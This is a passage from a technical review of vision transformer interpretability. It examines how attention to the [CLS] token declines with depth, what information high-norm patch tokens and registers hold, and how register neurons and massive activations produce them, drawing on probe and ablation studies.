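In the first layer of ViT-B, [CLS] has more than half of the total centrality, so no other token can be more central. In the last layer, it is about as central as an average patch, so some patches must rank above it. The decline is uneven. In ViT-L, CLS Centrality drops to 0.002 at layer 18, rises to 0.049 at layer 20 and falls to 0.001 at layer 22.

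CLS Centrality can fall for two reasons: the patches may attend less to [CLS], or [CLS] may attend less to itself. Suppose that every patch gives [CLS] a weight *r* and that [CLS] gives itself a weight *s*. The definition of the stationary distribution then leads to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{CLS}}=\frac{r}{r+1-s}$$

With *r* = 0.05 and *s* = 0.95, CLS Centrality is 0.5. If *s* drops to 0.05 while *r* stays the same, CLS Centrality drops to 0.05. The patches would still attend to [CLS] as much as before, but [CLS] would gather more from the patches because it attends to them more and to itself less. Krishna Kumar's figures don't show whether a drop in CLS Centrality comes from this or from the patches attending less to [CLS]. The last layer of ViT-B is an exception, because a CLS Centrality of 0.004 is possible only if the patches give [CLS] about 0.4% of their attention or less.

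### The shift from [CLS] to patches

Fesser and colleagues found a similar decline in DINOv2-Large, DINOv2-Giant and OpenCLIP-L/16. For each image and layer, they recorded which token received the most attention. In all three models, [CLS] was the main sink in the early layers, and patches were the main sinks in the deeper ones. None of these models learned from class labels, so the shift isn't limited to supervised classifiers.

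*Artifacts and Attention Sinks* shows the change layer by layer for one image in a CLIP ViT-L/14. In layers 9 and 10, the patches that are about to become sinks attend strongly to [CLS] and to themselves. In layers 11 to 13, they receive a large share of the attention from all tokens. An image usually has only two or three such patches.

Erel and colleagues got a different result, with [CLS] ranking first in almost all heads and layers of their models. They treated each head separately, whereas Krishna Kumar averaged the heads first, and most of their models were trained differently. Either difference could contribute to the disagreement. The tenfold attention ratio that Sun and colleagues found for [CLS] in DeiT-III is easier to reconcile, because it is averaged over all 12 layers and could hide a late decline.

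### Do better models bypass [CLS]?

Krishna Kumar interprets the decline as a sign that better models bypass [CLS] and rely on a "distributed consensus" among the patches. The argument begins with how similar the patch tokens of an image are to one another, which Krishna Kumar measures as their average cosine similarity after subtracting their mean. It describes three phases:

- **Cliff:** adding the position embeddings lowers the similarity from about 0.02 to slightly below zero.
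- **Plateau:** the similarity stays near zero for many layers.
- **Climb:** the patches become more alike in the last few layers.

The measurements support the first phase better than the last. In ViT-L, similarity rises late, from 0.060 at layer 19 to 0.111 at layer 23. In ViT-S, it peaks at 0.084 in layer 6 and falls to 0.012 by the end, while in ViT-B it never exceeds 0.014 after the first layer. All three models show a late rise only if one doesn't subtract the mean, but then the measure includes whatever all patches have in common.

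Krishna Kumar links the climb to neural collapse, a pattern that often appears in well-trained classifiers. The final vectors of images from the same class cluster tightly, and the averages of the different classes spread out at equal angles. A score called NC2 measures how far the class averages are from this ideal arrangement, with lower scores being better. The paper gives two sets of final-layer NC2 scores:

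| Model | Final CLS Centrality | NC2, first set | NC2, second set | Final probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 0.018 | 3.420 | 0.564 | 78.8 |
| ViT-B | 0.004 | 1.679 | 0.486 | 84.2 |
| ViT-L | 0.010 | 4.173 | 0.541 | 85.5 |

ViT-B has the lowest CLS Centrality and the best NC2 in both sets, but the worst model is ViT-L in the first set and ViT-S in the second. Only the first set fits Krishna Kumar's argument that ViT-L uses its extra layers for unproductive mixing and ends up with the worst geometry. "Best" and "worst" here refer only to geometry. ViT-L has the highest probe accuracy, although its confidence interval overlaps with ViT-B's.

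Krishna Kumar reports a rank correlation of about 0.89 between CLS Centrality and NC2. The calculation presumably includes individual layers, since three models alone, with no ties, could only give a rank correlation of ±0.5 or ±1. Both quantities tend to fall with depth, so they would be correlated across layers even if neither affected the other. Krishna Kumar acknowledges that the evidence is correlational, because the study examined finished models and didn't intervene in their training.

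A more serious problem is that CLS Centrality measures how much attention [CLS] receives, while the predicted class depends on the information [CLS] collects from other tokens. In ViT-B, probe accuracy rises from 48.9% to 84.2% over layers 8 to 11, while CLS Centrality is between 0.004 and 0.007. This much class information would be unlikely to build up in [CLS] if the model were bypassing it. Krishna Kumar treats the jump at layer 20 of ViT-L as an instability, but probe accuracy rises by 9.0 points in that layer, more than in any other.

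The high centrality in layer 0 is equally misleading. [CLS] is still identical for every image at that layer, so it can't give the patches any information about the image. It may absorb unneeded attention or supply a fixed signal.

The Attention Consensus Index doesn't establish a distributed consensus either. If every token gave 90% of its attention to the same patch and divided the rest in the same way, all rows of the matrix would be identical and the index would be exactly 1. We would therefore expect a high index and a low CLS Centrality if a few patches had replaced [CLS] as sinks, as they do in the models Fesser and colleagues studied.

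Krishna Kumar's other evidence for communication between patches is the Information Scrambling Index. It compares how well two linear decoders reconstruct each patch's initial embedding, one using only that patch's token and the other using all patch tokens. The index is the second decoder's score minus the first's, where a perfect reconstruction scores 1. In the last layer it is −0.001 for ViT-S, 0.009 for ViT-B and 0.031 for ViT-L. These differences are small, and they measure how far details of the original patches have spread to other tokens, not whether the patches agree on a class.

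### When the content of [CLS] affects the answer

One can test whether the model uses the information a probe can read from [CLS] by changing [CLS] partway through the network and seeing whether the prediction changes.

*Lab Note*, an informal online post from January 2026, describes such a test on five models: a supervised ViT, a DeiT, DINOv2, CLIP, and BEiT, which learns by reconstructing hidden patches. The experiment shuffles the [CLS] tokens among 128 images at a chosen layer, so most images continue through the network with another image's [CLS] token. This removes the information [CLS] held about the original image but leaves a normal [CLS] state, so it should disturb attention less than deleting the token would.

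The shuffle had little effect on accuracy except in the last few layers, even though probes could extract more and more class information from [CLS] well before then. For example, when the supervised ViT's own classifier was applied to [CLS] at layer 5, it chose the correct class only about 10% of the time but ranked it in the top 5% on average. The later layers evidently overwrite or outweigh whatever the early [CLS] contains.

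Besides [CLS], the DINOv2 classifier used the average of the patches, and the DeiT classifier used a second special token. These extra inputs could have hidden some of the effect of shuffling [CLS]. Without them, accuracy fell to chance when the shuffle came in the last layer, which confirms that it removed the information in [CLS]. The CLIP classifier used only the average of the patches, and shuffling [CLS] at any layer had little effect on it. This suggests that the patches can build up class information without drawing on [CLS], but it doesn't show when CLIP's own [CLS] output forms.

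Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) had already reached the same conclusion about patches by a different method in their peer-reviewed paper *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*. They applied a ViT-B/32's final classifier to each patch token, and the correct class ranked first for 60.73% of patches in the last layer. That figure didn't change when they cut the attention between the patches and [CLS], but it fell to 0.12%, close to the 0.1% expected by chance, when they stopped the patches from attending to one another. To encode the correct class, then, the patches need information from one another but not from [CLS].

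Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, traced the number of objects in an image, a different kind of global information. They trained a ViT-B/32 to count black squares and rectangles on a grid, which it learned to do perfectly. They then used activation patching, which copies a token's state from one image into the same layer of another image's computation. If the answer changes to match the first image, the copied state contained information the model uses.

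A probe could predict the count from [CLS] with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying [CLS] from one image to another changed the model's answer only in the final layers. Copying object patches changed the answer in the middle layers. Huang and Chang took an object that appeared both in an image with two objects and in an image with one, and copied its middle-layer token from the first image to the second. The model's answer changed from one to two, even though the second image already contained that object. The token must therefore have contained information about the rest of the first image, although a probe could not yet predict the exact count from it. By the final layers, a probe could predict the count from object patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying them no longer changed the answer.

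The transfer was incomplete with more objects. In one test, copying a rectangle's token from a three-object image into an image containing only the rectangle raised the model's answer from one to two, never to three. Huang and Chang found the same general pattern across 20 image pairs, though they tested only one model and very simple images.

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, removed [CLS] from the first 11 layers of a trained ViT-B/16 and inserted it in the twelfth, in the same state for every image. Without retraining, the model still classified 78.61% of the ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 84.20% when intact. A single layer was enough for [CLS] to collect most of what the classifier needs. The 5.6-point loss may not be due to losing image information stored in the early [CLS], because removing the token also shifts unneeded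 attention onto other tokens and leaves [CLS] without the changes that earlier layers make identically for every image.

At the end of the network, patch tokens hold global information too. When Ghiasi and colleagues applied the same classifier to single patches of the intact model, accuracy averaged 75.75%. They conclude that the last layer works like average pooling for all tokens. By contrast, Raghu and colleagues got poor results from single patches, but they used a different model and newly trained probes. They found that probes on [CLS] and on the average of all tokens were about equally accurate until the last several layers, where only the [CLS] probes kept improving. This also suggests that [CLS] gathers most of its information late.

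CLIP may be an exception. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained a simpler model to reproduce the output of every MLP in two CLIP ViT-B models. It builds each output as a sum of contributions from the same token's states in that layer and all earlier ones. Patch outputs came mostly from the layer itself, while [CLS] outputs also drew on many earlier layers. Keeping only the four highest-scoring of the 12 layer contributions to the final representation recovered the original accuracy, and removing the single highest-scoring one reduced accuracy substantially.

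This could mean that CLIP builds its [CLS] output more gradually than the shuffling results suggest for other models. But the scores also include any part of the output shared by every image, and an early [CLS] token could supply that part without holding any information about the image. A shuffling test on a CLIP model whose classifier does use [CLS] would help distinguish the two explanations.

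### Training a model with a late [CLS]

A trained model may depend on [CLS] in its early layers simply because it was trained with [CLS] there. Touvron and colleagues avoided this problem by training versions of the 12-layer DeiT-Small from scratch, each with [CLS] added at a different depth. Only patches pass through the layers before that point.

| Layer at which [CLS] enters | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
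|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 79.9 |
| 2 | 80.0 |
| 4 | 80.0 |
| 8 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 80.5 |
| 11 | 80.3 |
| No [CLS], average pooling | 80.3 |

Leaving [CLS] out of the first ten layers did not hurt image classification and may have helped, though the differences were small. These results don't suggest that classification needs [CLS] as an early hub.

The result doesn't fully hold for DINOv2. Marouani and colleagues trained ViT-L models with the DINOv2 method and compared the standard design with CaiT's, which adds [CLS] only for a final stage. Adding [CLS] late lowered ImageNet accuracy from 85.3% to 84.0%. The segmentation score on ADE20K, a dataset of labelled scenes, also fell from 45.7 to 43.5, so the patch representations got worse too.

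Most of the loss in classification disappeared when both designs had an attention bias, which adds a learned key and value to each head. Accuracy was then 85.4% with the standard [CLS] and 85.2% with the late one, and the gap in segmentation shrank from 2.2 points to 0.9. The added key and value are the same for every image, so they can't store information about a particular one, but they can absorb excess attention. An early [CLS] may have helped DINOv2 largely by doing the same.

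## What are high-norm patch tokens, and what information do they hold?

The patches that take over from [CLS] as the main attention sinks in deeper layers often also have far longer vectors than other patches. A vector's length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. High-norm tokens usually form in plain parts of an image, such as sky or a wall. They seem to hold little detail about their own patch, but a linear probe can often predict the class of the whole image from them. Their vectors also point in almost the same direction in every image, so some researchers doubt that they hold any information about the image.

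### How they came to light

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) set out to explain why LOST, a method that locates objects without labels, worked well with DINO but badly with its successor, DINOv2. On one standard set of photographs, LOST located an object correctly in 61.9% of images with DINO's features and in only 35.3% with those of a DINOv2 model. LOST relies on patch features that vary smoothly across the image, but DINOv2's had isolated spots in the background, which also drew a great deal of attention from [CLS].

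In DINOv2-Giant, the tokens at these spots had very long vectors at the model's output. Most patch tokens had norms between 0 and 100, while a small, separate group had much higher norms. Darcet and colleagues chose a cutoff of 150 by hand, which 2.37% of patch tokens exceeded, and note that the right cutoff varies between models. In *SINDER*, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024) measured average norms of 434.0 for the high-norm group and 57.6 for the other tokens on 500 ImageNet images.

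High norm and a large share of attention don't always occur together. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeats the 2023 experiments on more models and shows images in which a DINOv2-Large patch token dominates the attention of [CLS], though its final vector doesn't have an unusually high norm. These are only a few examples, and other researchers do find high-norm tokens in that model, but the examples are reason enough to measure attention and norm separately.

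### Where and when they form

High-norm tokens tend to form where a patch adds little to what its neighbours already show. Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours right after the patch embedding, before any attention layer had mixed information between them. Patches that later had high norms were unusually similar to their neighbours, and so largely redundant. They were also more often near the image border, perhaps because people tend to photograph objects in the centre. In their replication on DINOv2-Giant, Baxevanakis and colleagues found that high-norm patches were about 2.5 times as likely as others to lie in redundant areas.

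Being plain isn't enough to make a patch a high-norm token, though. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) cut two crops from the same image, one shifted diagonally by a single patch, so most patches had the same pixels in both. CLIP's high-norm tokens often moved to different patches. In CLIP ViT-B/16, turning one crop's map of [CLS] attention to high-norm tokens into the other's required moving the attention 5.4 patch widths on average, compared with 2.5 for the remaining tokens. Part of that difference may arise because attention to high-norm tokens falls on only a few patches, so much of it shifts when one of those tokens moves. Still, the same pixels can produce a high-norm token in one crop and an ordinary one in the other, so the outcome must also depend on the patch's position and the rest of the image.

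Darcet and colleagues saw a more direct effect of position. In the original DINOv2, high-norm tokens appeared more often in certain columns of the image, and at some positions more than 20% of tokens had high norms. They traced this striped pattern to how the position embeddings were resized during training. Correcting the resizing removed the stripes but not the high-norm tokens.

Within DINOv2, the tokens need depth, training time and size:

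- **Depth:** they separate from the other patches at around layer 15 of the 40 layers in DINOv2-Giant.
- **Training time:** they appear only after about a third of training.
- **Size:** of six sizes from Tiny to Giant, only the three largest (Large, Huge and Giant) have them.

High-norm tokens don't follow the same size rule in other model families. Darcet and colleagues found them in OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models as small as Base. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found that they first appear at layer 6 of 12 in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, and that [CLS] starts to attend strongly to single patches right after. Baxevanakis and colleagues also found them in DeiT-III Small, and found at least as many in OpenCLIP's Base model as in its much larger Huge model. They found none in DINO at any size they examined.

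Size alone therefore doesn't determine whether high-norm tokens form. The training method also seems to matter, but Darcet and colleagues couldn't identify which part of it is responsible. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that high-norm patches appeared again, mostly in the background, when training was scaled up to a 7-billion-parameter model without measures to prevent them.

### What probes can read from them

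Darcet and colleagues ran linear probes on DINOv2-Giant to find out what these tokens hold. Two of the probes tested for local information. The first predicted a patch's position in the grid and was correct for 41.7% of ordinary tokens and 22.8% of high-norm tokens. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.79 patches for ordinary tokens and 5.09 for high-norm ones. The second reconstructed the patch's pixels, with an error of 18.38 for ordinary tokens and 25.23 for high-norm ones.

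The third test was for global information. Darcet and colleagues took one random token of each kind from every image and trained a classifier to predict the image's class from that token alone. They did this on 14 datasets, seven of which are in the table.

| Dataset | Ordinary token (%) | High-norm token (%) | [CLS] (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (aircraft models) | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Cars (car models) | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |
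| CUB (bird species) | 18.6 | 84.9 | 91.3 |
| Pets (breeds) | 47.8 | 94.1 | 96.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (ten broad classes) | 97.1 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| Places205 (types of scene) | 53.1 | 55.1 | 66.4 |
| ImageNet | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |

High-norm tokens have the largest advantage on datasets with very similar classes. Almost any patch token is enough to tell a ship from a horse, but telling one airliner from another takes details that few patches show. The probe can identify the aircraft from a token that started as a patch of sky only if that token has gathered information from other tokens. High-norm tokens therefore collect information, but the probe doesn't show whether they also pass it to other tokens.

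The ImageNet result is unusual. The high-norm token beats the ordinary one by only 3.2 points and falls 17 points short of [CLS], whereas on 12 of the other 13 datasets it comes within about 8 points of [CLS] or exceeds it. Later studies found a larger advantage. In DINOv2-Large, Jiang and colleagues got 84.5% from a high-norm token, 85.6% from [CLS] and 73.3% from the patch at the centre of the image, which is a demanding comparison because it often shows the object itself. Baxevanakis and colleagues measured a gap of 18 points between high-norm and ordinary tokens in DINOv2-Giant, the model size used in the original experiment. The studies trained their probes differently, and Jiang and colleagues used a smaller model, so it isn't clear which figure is typical. In all of them, high-norm tokens held more information about the class than ordinary tokens did.

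### How far the results generalise

The replication covered three more ordinary vision transformers. Instead of using a fixed cutoff, Baxevanakis and colleagues classed the 2% of tokens with the highest norms as outliers. This always produces a group to test, even in a model such as DINOv2-Small, whose highest-norm tokens don't form a separate group. They included that model as a contrast.

| Model | Position: ordinary (%) | Position: top 2% (%) | ImageNet: ordinary (%) | ImageNet: top 2% (%) | ImageNet: [CLS] (%) |
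|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Giant | 45.5 | 7.6 | 50.0 | 68.3 | 81.6 |
| DeiT-III Medium | 7.5 | 7.1 | 69.2 | 79.0 | 81.1 |
| OpenCLIP-Base | 6.8 | 8.2 | 59.2 | 69.5 | 75.8 |
| DINOv2-Small | 28.1 | 19.2 | 55.6 | 57.0 | 74.8 |

The classification results support the 2023 claim. In the three models with true high-norm tokens, those tokens predict the class about 10 to 18 points better than ordinary ones. In DINOv2-Small the difference is only 1.4 points, so having one of the highest norms in a model doesn't by itself mean that a token holds global information.

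The evidence that high-norm tokens lose local information is less consistent. In OpenCLIP-Base, position predictions from high-norm tokens are exactly right slightly more often than those from ordinary tokens, but they are further off on average. In DeiT-III Medium, they are exactly right less often but closer on average. Position is hard to predict even from ordinary tokens in these two models, so high-norm tokens have little position information to lose. The pixel test is clearer, with a higher error for high-norm tokens in every row of the table.

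Both local tests may be flawed. Darcet and colleagues trained one probe per task, apparently on ordinary and high-norm tokens together. Ordinary tokens outnumber high-norm ones by about 40 to 1, so the probe is fitted mostly to ordinary tokens. It may fail on high-norm tokens, whose vectors are several times as long and point in a different direction, even if the local information is there. A probe trained only on high-norm tokens would be a fairer test. The classification result doesn't have this problem, because high-norm tokens scored higher than ordinary ones.

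The pattern did not hold in the two hierarchical models that Baxevanakis and colleagues also tested, which merge patches or restrict attention to small windows. In Swin-S, high-norm tokens gave slightly better image classification than ordinary ones (76.2% against 74.1%) and better reconstruction of their own pixels. In PVT-b2, they gave worse classification (63.5% against 69.3%), but their position could be predicted from them in 100% of cases, as one would expect if they always formed in the same place.

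*Norm or Direction?* (2026) looked at models from the Mamba family, which mix tokens without ordinary attention. In MambaOut, a classifier did best when it used only the 5% of tokens with the highest norms, and got worse as it used more. In VMamba, the classifier improved as it used more tokens, which suggests that class information there is spread across the image. A high norm alone therefore doesn't show what information a token holds in a new architecture.

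### Do the tokens depend on the image?

Wang and colleagues compared the directions of high-norm tokens instead of probing them. In DINOv2-Giant, two high-norm tokens from the same image differed by only 3.1 degrees on average, while two patch tokens of any kind differed by 72.8 degrees. When they averaged the high-norm tokens of each image, the averages differed by only 5.5 degrees across 500 images. They could also predict the shared direction from the model's weights alone. They concluded that high-norm tokens "primarily contain no input information", whether local or global.

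That conclusion seems to contradict the probes, since a vector that is the same for every image can't identify an aircraft. But an angle of 5.5 degrees is not small for a vector this long. If two tokens both have a norm of 434, the part of one that is perpendicular to the other has a length of

$$434\times\sin(5.5^\circ)\approx 42$$

Ordinary patch tokens in the same model have an average norm of 57.6, so the difference between two images' high-norm tokens can be nearly three-quarters as long as an ordinary token. A difference that large could carry a lot of information about the image.

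The angles between high-norm tokens also suggest that they hold such information. Averages of each image's high-norm tokens lie 5.5 degrees apart between images, while single high-norm tokens from one image lie 3.1 degrees apart. If the tokens varied only at random around one fixed direction, averaging would cancel some of the variation, and the averages should lie closer together than the single tokens. Something in these tokens must therefore differ systematically between images.

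*Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) explains how the two findings fit together. Lappe and Giese studied a version of DINOv2-Giant trained with register tokens, which take over the high norms from the patches. In the second-to-last layer, one register always had the highest norm, by a factor of about ten. Its average cosine similarity between images was 0.9989, but a few very large entries of the vector determined that value almost by themselves.

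In an invented example with three entries, the first is large in every image, and the other two depend on the image's content.

| | Image A | Image B | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token as stored | (100, 3, 0) | (100, 0, 3) | 0.999 |
| First entry scaled by 0.01 | (1, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 3) | 0.10 |

The stored tokens of the two images have a cosine similarity close to 1, but a linear probe can still separate them perfectly. It gives the first entry a weight of zero and subtracts the third from the second, which gives 3 for image A and −3 for image B.

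The network can do the same, because each stored vector passes through LayerNorm before attention uses it. LayerNorm's standardisation divides all entries by the same number, which alone wouldn't change the angle between two tokens much. It then multiplies each entry by its own learned scale, and Lappe and Giese show that the huge entries are much smaller after this step. The linear maps that compute queries, keys and values can shrink them further. A probe is also a linear map, so it resembles the next layer's computation far more closely than a cosine between stored vectors does.

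This measurement was made on a register, so it applies to high-norm patches only if registers have taken over their role. Lappe and Giese also plotted activations averaged over many images. The plot shows that the model can shrink the shared part, but it doesn't show how much the rest varies. The probes on the patches themselves provide the direct evidence that some image-specific information remains.

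A high cosine similarity therefore shows that most of a vector's squared length is common to all images, but the remainder could still hold information about the individual image. Subtracting the average high-norm token before comparing images would be a better test, because it removes the common part. An accurate probe shows that this information is present, even if it makes up a tiny share of the vector.

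When Darcet and colleagues compared OpenCLIP's patches by their keys or queries, the high-norm tokens appeared as isolated spots, but comparing patches by their values gave a smooth map. They suggest that the value projection filters these tokens out. The tokens can still pass information about the image to others if the projection removes only the large component they share, but not if it removes almost everything.

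### The same dispute in multimodal models

Many models that answer questions about images pass CLIP's patch tokens, including the high-norm ones, to a language model. Two studies disagree about whether the high-norm tokens are useful there.

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, support the view that high-norm tokens are empty, and conclude that they are redundant placeholders. They averaged the high-norm tokens in each of 1,000 images and found that the averages had a cosine similarity above 0.99 across images. When they removed these tokens from the input of LLaVA-1.5 7B, a multimodal model, its average benchmark score went from 52.7 to 52.8.

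In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) probed such tokens in CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model that also learns from images and captions. An image typically had three to five of them. For each image, they averaged these tokens and, for comparison, five random ordinary tokens. They then trained linear classifiers on these averages for four tasks, with 4,000 examples each.

| Task | Chance (%) | CLIP, ordinary (%) | CLIP, high-norm (%) | SigLIP, ordinary (%) | SigLIP, high-norm (%) |
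|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class of the object | 10.0 | 51.2 | 86.5 | 64.7 | 85.0 |
| Brightness of the image | 25.0 | 36.1 | 65.3 | 51.5 | 72.2 |
| Number of objects (1 to 4) | 25.0 | 44.7 | 55.5 | 49.5 | 59.9 |
| Quadrant that contains the object | 25.0 | 29.5 | 31.0 | 28.0 | 34.5 |

These results rule out the claim that CLIP's high-norm tokens are independent of the image, because no classifier could reach 86.5% from vectors that were the same for every image. Fan and colleagues' cosine similarity has the same weakness as the earlier one, since a shared component can push it above 0.99 whatever else the tokens hold. The table also shows that the tokens are good predictors of what is in the image and how bright it is, fairly poor predictors of how many objects there are, and barely better than chance at predicting where the object is.

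Fan and colleagues' removal of the tokens shows only that the language model can do without them, not that they hold no information. The model still has hundreds of other image tokens, which can supply the same information. Luo and colleagues ran the opposite experiment and gave the language model only the high-norm tokens. It did well on questions about simple images that call for an overall impression, but on questions about details in complex images, it did better without them. The tokens can therefore be informative even when the model doesn't need them.

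### Information the model may not use

Registers can hold information that the model makes little use of. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, could read class information from individual registers in small DINOv2 and DINOv3 models, but replacing the registers with those from other images changed the results by only about one percentage point. The same could be true of high-norm patches.

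In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both what information these tokens hold and how much the model uses it. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break a vector down into a small number of active features, and had a vision-language model describe the image patches that activated each feature most. Features from high-norm tokens mostly matched textures and backgrounds, whereas those from registers matched objects and other high-level concepts. Removing the five most active features from high-norm tokens reduced the similarity of the model's representations to the originals by 0.31%, compared with 48.17% for registers. They propose that high-norm tokens are a "texture sink" rather than a store of global information.

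The choice of model weakens this conclusion. The study used layer 8 of DINOv2-Small and took the top 2.37% of patch tokens by norm, which is the share of high-norm tokens that Darcet and colleagues had found in DINOv2-Giant. DINOv2-Small has no separate group of high-norm tokens, so these were probably just the ordinary tokens with the largest norms. Another problem is that the descriptions cover only the pixels under a token. For a true high-norm token, those pixels would usually be plain background, whatever information the token had gathered from the rest of the image.

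The removal test doesn't isolate particular content either. Removing the five least active of the features under study had an effect of 0.28% for high-norm tokens and 47.05% for registers, almost the same as removing the five most active. Varma and colleagues attribute the large drop for registers to the size of the disturbance rather than the meaning of the removed features.

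## How do high-norm tokens form?

In the most closely studied vision transformers, a high-norm token forms when a few MLP neurons become very active at one patch and add a long vector to its token. This vector points in nearly the same direction in every image. The other tokens then attend strongly to that patch. It is less clear why these tokens form at one plain patch rather than another, and why some training methods never produce them.

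### Register neurons

An MLP's neurons are the numbers between its two linear maps. ViT-Base has 3,072 of them in each layer. A neuron *n* has an activation *a<sub>n</sub>*, which depends on the token, and an output vector *u<sub>n</sub>*, which training has fixed. With a constant vector *b*, the MLP's output is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=b+\sum_{n}a_n(x)\,u_n$$

A neuron that is very active at one patch therefore pushes that token a long way along *u<sub>n</sub>*, whatever the image shows.

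Jiang and colleagues traced the source of the high norms in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 by recording the largest patch norm after every attention step and every MLP, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. The norm jumped at the MLP in layer 6, just before [CLS] starts to attend strongly to single patches. Fewer than ten neurons in that MLP were consistently very active at the patch with the highest norm. They mapped some of these neurons across whole images and found them active at the other high-norm patches too, but almost nowhere else.

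Jiang and colleagues call these "register neurons" and find them automatically in four steps:

1. Run the model on a set of images and mark every patch whose token has a norm above 75.
2. For each neuron in the layers before the jump, average its activation over the marked patches of an image.
3. Average the result over all images.
4. Keep the ten neurons with the highest averages.

The search stops at layer 5, so it leaves out the layer-6 neurons that produce the jump. The neurons it finds are already active at the same patches, and editing them also changes the layer-6 activations. Earlier layers therefore largely determine where the high norms will appear.

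Hong and colleagues object that this method needs hand-picked layers and thresholds for each architecture. They instead select layers containing a module that responds much more strongly to real tokens than to random vectors of the same length.

### Moving a high norm to another patch

To test whether register neurons cause the high norms, Jiang and colleagues changed where the neurons were active. They copied each neuron's highest activation in the image to a randomly chosen patch and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. In the last layer, only the chosen patch had a high norm, and only that patch attracted strong attention from [CLS]. The method also works for several patches at once, and in one example the high-norm tokens form a heart.

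Editing the same number of random neurons in each layer had little effect, even when the edit gave them the high activations of the register neurons. A large activation is therefore not enough, and the direction of the neuron's output vector must matter too.

The experiment also worked in DINOv2-Large. There, the jump comes at the MLP of layer 17, where fewer than 25 neurons stand out. Jiang and colleagues edited 45 neurons from that layer and earlier ones. They didn't study whether attention layers or position embeddings also help create high-norm tokens.

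Moving a high norm onto a patch also suppresses what the patch shows. CLIP often misclassifies a photograph if someone has written the name of a different object on it. In a set of about 1,000 such images, the writing caused a misclassification 50.5% of the time. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high norms onto the patches with the text, the error rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they painted over the text with its average colour (7.6%). This is stronger evidence than the position and pixel probes that high-norm tokens lose local information, because it doesn't depend on how well a probe fits unusual vectors.

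### Removing the high norms

Jiang and colleagues could also move the activations to an extra token outside the image, called a test-time register, without reducing accuracy. Removing the activations by setting the register neurons to zero at every token lowered OpenCLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet from 71.3% to 55.6%. The model classified each image by comparing it with a text description of every class.

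They then gave each head an attention bias, with its key and value fixed at a test-time register's averages over 1,000 images. Accuracy returned to 71.3%, even though no token had an unusually high norm any more. For this task, the heads need something to attend to, but it can be the same for every image, so the class information that probes find in high-norm tokens seems unnecessary here.

Sinks may also become unnecessary before the last layers. When *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* replaced the sinks in the final layers of a CLIP ViT-L/14 with nearby ordinary tokens, the model ranked the correct photograph first for 37.5% of captions, up from 35.3%.

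### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that such tokens supply a constant. They define a massive activation as a single entry of a token's vector whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In the language model LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 entries in a layer's output qualified. The largest was 2,622, while the median was 0.2.

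CLIP ViT-L and DINOv2 ViT-L also have a few extremely large entries in some of their patch vectors. These entries always occupy the same positions in the vector, but they appear on different patches in different images. Their values changed little across 1,000 images.

To test whether the values matter, Sun and colleagues altered the two largest activations in CLIP ViT-L at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero lowered ImageNet accuracy significantly, but setting them to their average values had a negligible effect. In LLaMA2-7B, setting four massive activations to zero similarly lowered average accuracy on five language tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while using their average values gave 68.94%. They conclude that massive activations act as biases, constants that the model uses regardless of its input.

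This test leaves all the other entries alone, so they can still hold the information about the image that probes detect.

However, LayerNorm weakens those other entries before attention uses them. Suppose a token has 768 entries, one equal to 100 and the others about 1 in size. The standard deviation is about 3.7, so standardisation reduces the large entry to about 27 and the others to about 0.27. In an ordinary token, the others would stay near 1. This weakening of the token's own content may be why the writing in the CLIP experiment lost its influence.

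Sun and colleagues also tested why models develop massive activations. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch and gave one version a learned attention bias. That version had no massive activations and predicted text as well as the standard model. Another version, with an extra learned token at the start of the text, still developed them. This suggests that massive activations form because attention heads need a constant bias that the standard architecture doesn't provide directly.

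### Predicting the direction from the weights

The authors of *SINDER*, Wang and colleagues, asked where the shared direction of high-norm tokens comes from. They approximated each layer of DINOv2-Giant by a linear map, using three simplifications:

- The input is a single token, so its attention weight is always 1 and only the value and output maps remain.
- LayerNorm doesn't divide by the standard deviation.
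- A linear map, fitted to 100,000 random inputs, replaces the nonlinear part of the MLP.

Apart from constant terms, layer *i* then multiplies the token by a matrix *E<sub>i</sub>*, and all layers up to that point multiply it by the product *G<sub>i</sub>*. A singular value decomposition splits this product into separate directions:

$$G_i=E_iE_{i-1}\cdots E_0,\qquad G_i\,x=\sum_k\sigma_k\,(v_k\cdot x)\,u_k$$

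The matrix takes the token's component along each input direction *v<sub>k</sub>*, scales it by the singular value σ<sub>k</sub>, and maps it to the output direction *u<sub>k</sub>*. If σ₁ is much larger than the rest, most outputs point almost exactly along *u*₁, the leading left singular vector. If every layer scaled the same direction by a factor of 1.3 and left the others unchanged, the token's component along that direction would grow 190-fold in 20 layers.

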